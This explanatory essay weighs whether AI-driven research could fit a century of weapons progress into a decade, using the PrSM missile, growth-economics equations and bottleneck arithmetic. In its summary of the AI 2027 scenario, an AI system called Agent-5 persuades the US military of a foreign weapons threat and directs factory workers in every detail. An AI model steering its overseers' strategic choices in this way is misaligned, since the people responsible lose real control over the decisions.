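# Could automated research compress decades of weapons development into a few years?

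## The claim, and how a weapon gets from idea to first use

Weapons development turns a military need into equipment that a fighting force can use. The most expensive American programmes take, or are expected to take, just over 12 years on average to do this, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. Some writers on AI and national security claim that automated research, meaning research and engineering done by AI systems in place of human researchers, would take military technology through a century of change in under ten years. The compression factor is the number of years the progress would take at the historical rate divided by the number it actually takes, so a century of progress in a decade is a factor of 10.

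The best-known version of the claim comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which a billion superintelligent scientists do the research. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A paper on international security that OpenAI hosts uses the same ratio, a century of military science every decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar claim about technology as a whole.

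### What "a century of progress" could mean

Progress in weapons has no standard unit, so the size of the claim depends on the unit a writer picks. Aschenbrenner mostly counts new kinds of weapon. His comparison runs from horses, rifles and trenches through tanks, supersonic fighters and intercontinental missiles to stealth. This reading is the most dramatic and the hardest to turn into a rate, because new kinds arrive irregularly and nobody has a rule for deciding what counts as one. A drone, for example, could be classed as a new kind of weapon or as a small aircraft without a pilot.

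Performance is easier to measure, since range, speed and accuracy all have units. But gains in performance can stop mattering. A missile that can already reach any point on the globe gains little from ten times the range. Another possible measure is cost per effect, which Aschenbrenner also uses when he describes a "destruction/$" curve, meaning that a given amount of destruction keeps getting cheaper. Much of that drop in cost comes from mass production, so it may appear years after the first units, or without any new weapon at all.

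MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation doesn't rest on any of these. They define a century of progress by economy-wide productivity, which they take to grow at 1.25 percent a year, or about 3.5-fold over 100 years. To fit that into ten years, productivity would have to grow by about 13 percent a year. This would be an enormous economic change, but it is an average, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could happen even if some fields made no progress. Weapons that need a lot of building and testing might be among the slower fields, so the economy-wide argument alone doesn't show that missiles or submarines would be developed faster.

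The measures can give very different results for the same decade of work. The US Army's Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), for example, replaces an older missile with a maximum range of 300 kilometres. It represents no progress if we count only new kinds of weapon, since both are surface-to-surface missiles for the same launchers. Its required range is 400 kilometres, a gain of a third. Each launcher can also carry twice as many missiles, because a container holds two PrSMs but only one of the older missiles.

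### The stages, through one missile

PrSM is a convenient example of the stages of weapons development because it is an ordinary weapon with a well-documented schedule. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, describes the usual cycle in an essay for the Modern War Institute: people get ideas from battlefield observations, researchers establish the science, engineers design and build prototypes, testers check them, and factories scale up production. Every stage involves thinking (also called cognitive labour), building, measuring, and waiting for a part, a test range or an approval.

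Defining the need is nearly all thinking. Staff compare options, write down what the weapon must do and argue over money, then wait for approval. According to the 2020 *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* entry from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, the office approved a first test plan in July 2016, and on 31 March 2017 the Army got authority to start maturing the technology.

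Basic science played little part, because propulsion, guidance and warheads all relied on established physics. A weapon that depended on a new material or physical effect could spend years at this stage. The theoretical work would consist of thinking but, as Lavelle stresses, someone would also have to make the material, measure it, and wait for the result before choosing the next experiment.

The Army hired two competitors, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, to design and build prototypes, and wanted flights by March 2020. Design is again intellectual work, consisting of calculations, drawings, simulations and software. Technicians then have to make the parts, assemble them and fire the result. Raytheon ran into technical trouble while testing components, missed the deadline and withdrew. Lockheed Martin successfully flew three prototypes between December 2019 and April 2020. The first flight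 came 33 months after the authorisation. DOT&E does not report how much of that time went to design and how much to physical work, and much of the dispute about AI depends on that split.

Programme managers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 to 9. The levels below follow GAO's definitions, and their match to the stages is approximate.

| Level | What the developers have shown | Nearest stage |
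|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, in paper studies | Basic science |
| 2 | A possible application, still speculative | Basic science |
| 3 | Laboratory checks of predictions about separate elements | Basic science |
| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory, in rough form | Design |
| 5 | Components working with realistic supporting elements in a simulated environment | Design |
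| 6 | A representative prototype working in a relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory | Prototype |
| 7 | A prototype close to the planned system working in real operating conditions | Prototype |
| 8 | The finished system passing its tests | Developmental testing |
| 9 | The system working on real missions or in realistic operational tests | Operational testing and use |

GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, but the step from level 2 to level 3 is just as relevant to the argument about AI. Analysis alone can take an idea to level 2. Under the current definitions, every later level requires physical evidence, and more of it at each step. Militaries could rewrite those definitions if simulations became trustworthy enough.

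Developmental testing checks whether the weapon meets its specification. Engineers fly it, compare the measurements with their predictions, fix what went wrong and fly it again. PrSM passed its formal development decision in September 2021 and finished its production qualification shots in April 2025, according to DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* entry for 2025. Qualification means the tests and records that show a material, part or process is fit for a stated use. The US Navy has told the maker of another missile, the AARGM-ER, that it will accept no deliveries until qualification and flight tests show that the missile is safe and performs as expected.

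That second missile also shows how thinking and testing depend on each other. Software makes up 0.6 percent of its acquisition cost, yet GAO lists software problems among the main causes of its delays. The programme blamed one failed flight, in February 2025, on a lack of rigour in the contractor's software work. The date for initial capability slipped from July 2024 to September 2026. One would expect automated researchers to write and check code well, so they might have prevented much of this. But the faults came to light in testing, and any fix then needed another flight to prove it.

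Flight tests also need enough space. In 2020 DOT&E was still helping the Army look for a site long enough for PrSM's greater ranges, and one option was to fire into the ocean. DOT&E later urged the Army to keep working towards a long-range flight corridor in the continental United States. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted DOT&E on a similar problem with an Air Force hypersonic missile, whose schedule suffered from a shortage of flight corridors, target areas and support equipment. The Air Force had aimed its test shots at open ocean, which limited the data it could collect.

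Operational testing checks whether the weapon works in soldiers' hands. In 2020 the Army planned a limited user test for the spring of 2023, but it completed that test in December 2024. The full operational test ran from May to September 2025, and soldiers fired four missiles at a mock staging area 200 kilometres away, as Ames (2025) reported for the Army in *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series*. The Army has since overcome failures in the first phase, but GAO links them to a six-month delay in the decision on full-rate production.

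The thinking at this stage goes into planning the test and analysing the data. AI could plausibly shorten the analysis, for which DOT&E had asked the Army to leave enough time. The number of missiles is a harder limit, because better analysis gets more out of each shot but somebody still has to build and fire each missile. A missile that works only 47 percent of the time would still succeed in all four shots about once in twenty tries (0.47 to the power of 4 is roughly 0.05). The Army also had evidence from earlier flights, but DOT&E still wanted it to pay for more missiles to give the reliability results statistical confidence.

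The end point is initial capability, when the first units of a new weapon are ready for a military force to use. GAO's definition adds that some units have received the system and can operate and maintain it. In practice the line is blurry, as the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) shows. The U.S. Army's *Precision Strike Missile Success at Talisman Sabre* dates delivery of the first early-capability missiles to 2023. The production decision came on 2 July 2025, according to the Army's *Precision Strike Missile Increment 1 Achieves Milestone C Approval*, and the Army expected formal initial capability in early 2026. Fletcher (2026), in *US launches Precision Strike Missiles in Iran war in first combat use*, reports that American forces had fired PrSM at Iranian targets by 4 March 2026, its first use in combat. Counting from the authorisation in March 2017, the missile took about six and a half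 years to reach its first early users and nine to be used in combat. Any compression factor for weapons therefore depends on which end point its author uses.

### Throughput and serial time

The time it takes to develop one weapon is different from the rate at which new weapons appear. Throughput is the number of experiments, prototypes, tests or, in this case, whole weapons programmes that a country can complete in a given time. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must be done one after another, however many people or machines are available.

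A long programme does not by itself mean slow progress, though starting more programmes does not make any of them shorter. Suppose a country starts one ten-year weapons programme every year from 2030. It gets its first weapon in 2040 and another each year after that, but the weapon that arrives in 2049 is based on choices its designers made in 2039. If the country starts two programmes a year instead, it gets two weapons a year, each still based on ten-year-old decisions. If it cuts every programme to two years and keeps to one start a year, it gets one weapon a year, but the decisions are only two years old and it has two programmes running at any time instead of ten.

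Armies already stagger their work in this way. In September 2026, with the first PrSM in production, the US Army signed agreements with five companies to build prototypes of an advanced long-range missile under the same programme (Sampson, 2026, *US Army selects five companies for PrSM development*). One of the five is RTX, the parent of the Raytheon business that dropped out in 2020. Overlap brings the next version sooner, but work on it starts before developers have learned everything they can from the last one.

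Old decisions matter more when science moves quickly. GAO already warns that programmes that fix requirements years in advance risk delivering systems that are "already obsolete". The United States has long planned its defences around predictable technological progress, but researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory now reject that assumption, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*. The paper hosted by OpenAI uses the Columbia-class submarine as its example. If military science advanced a century per decade, then before the last of the twelve planned boats was first deployed, science would be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that boat's service life.

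The distinction also shows what a factor of 10 would require. Suppose automated researchers start a hundred ten-year programmes at once in 2030, and all hundred weapons arrive in 2040. Counted by new kinds of weapon, that might look like a century's worth of progress. But no weapon in the batch could draw on another's finished tests or use in the field, and much of the last century's progress came from weapons that built on their predecessors. If a century holds ten such generations, and each needs the results of the one before, fitting them into a decade leaves one year per generation. PrSM took nine years, even though it involved little new science.

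There are three main positions on how far AI could close that gap. Aschenbrenner expects near-total compression, in which enough automated researchers would advance military technology as a whole by a century in less than a decade, despite any remaining frictions. Lavelle argues that physical work would set the pace, because laboratories, production lines and test ranges become the scarce inputs once intelligence is plentiful. The third position is uneven compression, in which fields that advance through reasoning or simulation would speed up far more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse supply the reasoning for this position, though they also think technology overall is likely to advance by a century in a decade.

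## The case that a century of weapons progress could fit into a decade

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would mean having "billions of automated scientists and engineers and technicians", each much smarter than the best human scientist and inventing day and night. He imagines them repeating the military progress of the 20th century in three steps of a couple of years each, from trenches to tanks, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, and finally to stealth. The real sequence ran from about 1914 to 1991, so covering it in six years would be about 13 times faster.

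He accepts that nobody knows the limits of science and that "many frictions" could slow things down, but he doesn't think a decisive advantage depends on anything godlike. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with what he regards as a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. A country that got superintelligence two or three years before its rivals would gain a lead of roughly that size if its military technology advanced ten times faster than theirs.

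This reply supports Aschenbrenner's conclusion about who would win a war better than it supports his claim that a century of progress could fit into a decade. If frictions cut the speedup from a factor of 10 to a factor of 4, a three-year head start would give a nine-year lead, which might still be enough to win, but a decade would bring only 40 years of progress.

Many people share his military conclusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and lists the capabilities its holders expect, drawing on Aschenbrenner and the American think tank RAND. These include new weapons of mass destruction, defences against such weapons, drone swarms, and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation. A cyberattack is mostly software, so it would meet far fewer physical obstacles than a new missile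 or interceptor.

### Aschenbrenner's factor of ten

Aschenbrenner works out a speed-up in any detail only for AI research itself. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier chapter, he expects about 100 million automated researchers, soon working at up to 100 times human speed, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He treats this as a million times more effort and expects it to make progress ten times faster, an estimate he calls conservative. The speed-up is so much smaller than the increase in effort mainly because AI researchers have to run experiments on computers, and the automated ones would have no more computing power than people do.

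So his factor of ten already assumes that experiments are the main bottleneck, and it depends on the new researchers getting ten times as much out of the same computers. They could try ideas at small scale first, and check each experiment so thoroughly that it works the first time. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding trivial bugs and running only the most informative experiments should cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He also describes an intern who kept proposing experiments that a senior researcher considered unnecessary because the results were already predictable. An AI that had studied every past experiment might develop much better intuitions about results.

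Weapons research, unlike AI research, can't be done entirely on computers. Aschenbrenner starts with AI research for this reason, and notes that biology, for example, might require lots of laboratory work. For other fields, he relies on scale. He writes that Einstein alone couldn't have built a semiconductor industry, but a billion superintelligent scientists and engineers, with fast robots to do the manual work, would make extraordinary advances within years. He thinks robots might cause a few years of delay at most, because he regards robotics as mainly a software problem. He also suggests that competition might force governments to remove man-made barriers to military production. These are reasons to expect a large speed-up in weapons development, but not estimates of its size.

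The supply of researchers, at least, looks more plausible than it did when he wrote in 2024. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what happens once AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that a single leading company's computers could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. They also accept that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

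### How much research a century would take

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, uses a figure of tenfold acceleration, although it applies to technology as a whole. The paper introduces the figure with a thought experiment in which everything from 1925 to 2025 happens ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect every process to speed up evenly, but the example illustrates what a factor of 10 would mean for one weapon.

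They then ask how much research effort it would take. The answer is far more than ten times today's, because of two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work (the "fishing out" effect). And people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the progress (the "stepping on toes" effect). A standard equation from growth economics, called an idea production function, includes both:

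growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, measured in equivalent human researchers, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ represents stepping on toes. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times faster (100^0.75). The exponent β represents fishing out. They set it at 2.4, so each time the technology level doubles, the same effort produces only about a fifth as much growth.

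Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the effective number of researchers had risen about 20-fold since 1930 while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. The equation fits this history. In steady growth, S^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so if effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent.

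Fitting a century of progress into a decade means progressing ten times as fast for ten years. To reach that rate at once, research effort would have to jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times. Effort would then have to keep growing, or fishing out would drag the rate back down. Keeping technology growing at 12.5 percent a year takes 40 percent more effort every year (12.5 × 2.4 / 0.75), a 29-fold rise over the decade. Together, the initial jump and the later growth would multiply effort by about 620 (21.5 × 29). Since a sudden jump is unrealistic, MacAskill and Moorhouse also solve the equation for smooth growth and find that effort would have to double roughly every year, a rise of about 1,000-fold over ten years.

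The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, or about half in a decade, which is far too slow to fit a century of weapons progress into that time. AI research effort could grow much faster, even in what MacAskill and Moorhouse call their conservative case. This case starts when AI matches the combined effort of all human researchers, and it assumes that a shortage of electrical power has already stopped training runs from getting larger. Better algorithms still make AI about 2.5 times more efficient each year, or 10,000 times over the decade. Each year, companies also double the computing power they use to run AI, which multiplies research effort by another 1,000 over the decade.

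Multiplying the entries in the paper's table gives a ten million-fold increase in AI research effort at the low end. A later passage puts the low end at ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the table, so ten million is the figure to use. In the aggressive case, where AI also accelerates its own improvement, the increase is a hundred trillion-fold.

When MacAskill and Moorhouse put the conservative case into the equation, technology becomes about 50 times more advanced over the decade, which would have taken more than 300 years at the old rate. Diminishing returns are severe, since ten million times the effort gives a compression factor of only about 30. But the projected effort is so large that the conclusion could hold even if the estimates were far off. If AI effort doubled only half as many times, it would still grow about 3,000-fold, or three times the growth needed to fit a century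 of progress into the decade.

A more serious worry is that the model extrapolates far beyond its data. Bloom and colleagues studied a period in which research effort grew about 20-fold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the results to ten-million-fold growth. Laboratories, workshops and test sites expanded along with the number of researchers during that period. A value of λ from those years may therefore overstate progress in a decade when the amount of thinking grows without any growth in equipment.

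### Equipment and waiting time

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to allow for this by splitting research effort into cognitive labour (C) and physical inputs (P), meaning hands-on work and equipment such as laboratories and pilot plants:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The exponents come from American spending figures, in which labour makes up about 70 percent of the cost of research and development. If P doesn't grow, cognitive labour has to provide the whole increase, and the requirement rises from 620-fold to 620^(1/0.7), or about 10,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the same figure more roughly, by multiplying their 1,000-fold requirement by 10. Their conservative projection is still a thousand times larger than the 10,000-fold requirement. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade, "or far more", is "more likely than not".

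| Research effort over the decade | Increase |
|---|---|
| Human researchers at 4 percent a year | About 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century, with a jump at the start | About 620-fold |
| Needed for a century, with smooth growth | About 1,000-fold |
| Needed if physical inputs stay fixed | About 10,000-fold |
| Projected AI effort, conservative case | About 10 million-fold |
| Projected AI effort, aggressive case | About 100 trillion-fold |

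The conclusion depends heavily on the form of that second equation. Because C and P multiply each other, a shortage of equipment makes thinking less productive but never useless. Every tenfold increase in C raises S about fivefold, however few laboratories there are. Anyone who believes that one slow but necessary step can hold up everything else (the weak-link objection) would therefore reject the equation.

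Waiting time is a bigger problem for the model than equipment, as MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss in a note. Suppose a growing population of AI researchers starts with the tasks that are easiest to divide up. Eventually extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do, and progress has to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. In this version the growth rate depends on the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, as in the original equation. With ten million times the effort, technology grows about 13 times faster than before. That is still more than the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century into a decade, but the calculation omits fishing out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

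The factor of 13 also applies only at the end of the decade, when effort has risen ten million-fold. If effort grows fivefold every year, progress over the decade averages about seven times the old rate, which adds up to about 70 years of progress. The aggressive case would give about 130 years. Fishing out would lower both figures. So if serial experiments limit research in this way, the conservative case falls short of a century.

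MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade begins soon after AI matches human research effort. They accept that faster research might take a few years to speed up technological progress, but they say this lag would only delay the century's worth of advances. That would be true of weapons programmes that run independently of each other, but if each new weapon needs test results from the one before, the lag recurs with every generation.

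### Getting more from fewer tests

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give some practical reasons to think experiments wouldn't hold research back as much as people expect. One is that fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could make up for slow progress elsewhere when progress is averaged across fields. This argument doesn't help much with weapons, because advances in mathematics can't substitute for a submarine that a navy needs. It would help more if military progress included hacking tools.

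MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect gains in fields that depend on experiments, because AI researchers could develop theory and reanalyse old data. As an example of how much a specialised AI can add, they cite Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. They estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and they note that experiments still reveal details that it doesn't. Old flight-test records might be similarly useful for designing familiar kinds of missile or aircraft, but a new kind of weapon would have no such records.

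Simulations could replace some physical experiments if engineers can trust them. MacAskill and Moorhouse name materials science and robotics among the fields where this could happen. Both fields matter for weapons.

Where a physical test is still necessary, AI could prepare for it very carefully. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if equipment is the scarce input, it becomes worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments, collecting huge amounts of data and analysing it in detail. For a missile, this might mean putting more sensors on each flight and choosing flight conditions that would distinguish between possible faults. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to buy more equipment. At first people could move into running experiments under AI direction, often many at once, and robots could take over later.

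Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and treat thinking as a substitute for testing in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first concede that a civilisation of very fast thinkers would still have to wait for experimental results now and then. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster overall.

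But they think clever researchers could also shorten the time spent on experiments. With more thought, researchers sometimes find that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a faster test that is about as reliable. Researchers could also run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel, or test several things at once and separate the effects afterwards, which makes sense if they can do the extra thinking quickly. They could build devices that do the experiments faster. Or they could take their ten best guesses and build something that works whichever guess is right, without testing any of them.

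For the last of these, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the GPS satellites, which engineers programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. A weapons designer could similarly make a part strong enough for every load the theories predict. That could mean fewer tests, but it would add weight and cost, which the designer may be trying to reduce.

Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years. It took 13, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two, using improved methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they worked at least five times faster in those two years than in the previous eleven. This is good evidence that people can greatly speed up a bottleneck if they keep working on it. But the better methods came late, so the project finished only two years early. Genome mapping also repeats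 similar measurements a vast number of times, which makes it easier to speed up with better machines than a weapons programme that needs a few very different tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers can test their work cheaply, so they write something that doesn't quite work and then fix it. Testing a space probe is very expensive, so engineers think far harder about getting it right before launch. They also fit it with general-purpose instruments, in case somebody thinks of a new experiment later. A missile is more like a space probe than like software. The comparison shows that people plan more carefully when tests are expensive, but it is weaker evidence that planning saves time, since space probes take years to build and go through long tests on the ground.

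Yudkowsky and Soares's boldest example is general relativity, which astronomers tested on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. They put the wait for that test at eight years, though four would be fairer, since Einstein completed the theory in 1915. They argue that the wait didn't hold up any real science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. A careful thinker, they say, could have accepted it without the eclipse.

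That may be right about theories. But weapons developers also need to know whether the object that came out of the factory will work. An engineer can understand rocket motors perfectly and still not know that one batch has a crack in it. Thinking alone wouldn't find faults like this, so the developers would have to rely on the faster and more parallel tests that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They accept that the need for data may limit how fast AI can act. They expect the limit to be a lot weaker than it seems, but they don't estimate how much weaker.

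### New weapons within months

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the most concrete picture of this in *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates they offered as their best guess about the future. In one of its two endings, AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. By mid-2028 the leading American system, Agent-5, has convinced the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. It promises that within a few months it can supply weapons that can resist them. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing.

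Both countries then set up special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where AI plans the work and officials waive bureaucratic rules. Agent-5 instructs human workers in every detail of factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the factories produce a million new robots a month. In 2029, both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new intercontinental missiles that are harder to intercept, and new interceptors.

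A few months would be extraordinarily fast for developing even one weapon. PrSM took about six and a half years to reach its first early users, so developing a similar missile in four months would be about 20 times faster. The scenario doesn't break those months down into design, prototypes and tests. Kokotajlo and colleagues give more support for the speed of the industrial build-up. They compare it to how countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and point out that a modern car plant produces about its own weight in vehicles within a year. Both comparisons are about production, which can start only once there is a working design.

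The same scenario treats experiments as a serious limit on AI research. In September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each of which is better than any human and thinks roughly 50 times faster. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, because they don't have enough computing power for their experiments. *AI 2027* gives no similar estimate of how much test ranges or prototype workshops would slow weapons research.

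So far, AI has improved somewhat more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent in July 2026. None of these measures covers weapons, which don't appear in the scenario until 2028.

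Forecasts have since moved earlier. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The second milestone matters more for weapons because it includes engineering as well as AI research. If it arrives that soon, the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could begin in about 2028.

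## The case that building and testing would set the pace

Even if AI could do nearly all intellectual work by 2028, someone would still have to build and test each new weapon. In his Modern War Institute essay, Sean Lavelle therefore expects laboratories, production lines, test ranges and combat data to replace human intelligence as the scarce inputs. AI could plan and simulate very quickly, but Lavelle thinks general-purpose robots are still too clumsy for many of the jobs in building military hardware.

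Combat data may be the hardest of these inputs to produce on demand. Lavelle's example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported that it had poor range and performed badly at altitude, so engineers gave it a different engine. A cleverer designer might have foreseen those faults, but enemies also change tactics during a war, and designers can't study a tactic before anyone has used it.

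Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a similar argument about drones in Ukraine. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and expects that even a much better AI would need advice from the front line or have to see its first prototypes crash. Reed admits this is partly a guess, and thinks today's AI could already help people design drones faster.

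Lavelle writes that human-level AI could shorten military innovation from decades to "mere weeks", a speedup of hundreds of times. He gives no calculation for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay unless a country already has plenty of factories and test sites. He recommends building them now, along with satellite links that could send data from any flight, patrol or submarine mission to the United States within seconds.

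In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory calls this change the "scarcity inversion". The paper describes a hypothetical search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The programme picks six to make, but only two fit into the instrument schedule.

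One objection is that AI would also get better at choosing what to test and at interpreting the results. DeBardeleben agrees, but replies that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made. That is convincing where the measurement is necessary, but it doesn't settle how many of today's measurements are necessary.

### How much time faster thinking could save

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that dates from 1967, turns this argument into arithmetic. It gives the most that a computer can gain from extra processors when part of the job has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for work that people share with AI. For a weapons programme, it becomes:

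speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time spent on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking gets. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). The same formula applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip, where travel is the part that gets faster.

The most expensive American programmes last about 12 years on average. If half of that time goes on thinking, and AI thinks ten times faster, six years of thinking shrink to about seven months and the programme takes 6.6 years. Even if AI thought infinitely fast, the programme would still take six years. The table gives results for other illustrative shares.

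| Share of time spent thinking | Years left if thinking is 10 times faster | Years left if thinking takes no time | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 10 |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires that thinking take up at least 90 percent of the original time, or that the physical steps shrink too. In the 50 percent case, the physical steps would have to go five times faster, from six years to 1.2, even if thinking took no time. The table also shows that the gains from better AI shrink quickly. In the same case, once thinking is ten times faster, it makes up only 9 percent of the remaining time, so speeding it up further saves little.

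Real values of p are hard to find. The Pentagon's reports on PrSM, for instance, don't separate design time from physical work. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025), who studies turbulence, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what slows commercial aviation, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.4. For pure mathematics the guess is 90 percent, which would allow a factor of 10. But the aviation figure takes into account new production lines, retrained pilots and the replacement of whole fleets. For a weapon, much of that work comes after the first units are ready, so p could be higher up to that point.

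Budgets are also a poor guide to p. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 70 percent is labour's share of research spending, and a programme can spend little money while it waits a year for a test range. Thinking counts towards p only if the next step has to wait for it. If engineers write a missile's software while waiting for a factory to make its rocket motors, finishing the software early doesn't bring the first flight forward.

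### How well thinking can replace equipment

Amdahl's law treats thinking and physical work as separate steps, each with a fixed amount to do. Economists use a more flexible version, in which researchers can make up for a shortage of equipment by thinking more, or the reverse. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. If it is zero, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is one, which is the Cobb-Douglas form that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, extra thinking always helps, though each addition helps less. If it is below one, extra thinking can raise research output only up to a limit.

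When cognitive labour (C) and physical inputs (P) have equal shares, the standard formula is:

research output = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose C and P both start at 1, and C rises to 10,000 while P stays at 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where ρ approaches zero, output is √(CP), so it rises 100-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2/(1/C + 1/P). Output rises to 1.9998 and can never exceed 2, however much thinking anyone adds.

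| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 10,000 times more thinking | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 100 | No limit |

A tenfold gain with fixed equipment therefore requires an elasticity of at least 0.77. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research effort has to rise about 600-fold. If we keep their 70 and 30 percent shares but set the elasticity to 0.5, unlimited thinking raises research effort only 3.3-fold, and technology advances about 2.5 times faster. Changing the elasticity, which they don't measure, can thus reduce a decade's progress from a century's worth to about 25 years' worth.

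Estimates of that number vary widely, and the ones below don't come from weapons development. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing, which would cap the gain at a factor of about 5. Epoch AI adds that scientists have already automated a lot of their programming and laboratory work without a dramatic acceleration in science.

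In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) reports an earlier study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study's results imply an elasticity of about 0.5 for the median field. But they are based on how output changed with the people on a team, so they measure how well one researcher can make up for another. Equipment might be easier or harder to replace.

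This question has probably had the most attention in AI research, and even there the answer depends on how researchers set up the problem. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power in two ways. It was about 2.6 when the estimate included all the computing power available for research, which means labour could easily replace computing power. When the estimate instead used the number of experiments companies could run at close to the size of their largest models, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra labour could do almost nothing to make up for a shortage of those experiments.

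Weapons developers face much the same choice. If engineers can learn most of what they need to know about a full-size rocket motor by testing a small one on a bench, they can run many cheap tests and think hard about the results. If they can learn it only by flying the complete missile, extra thinking helps far less.

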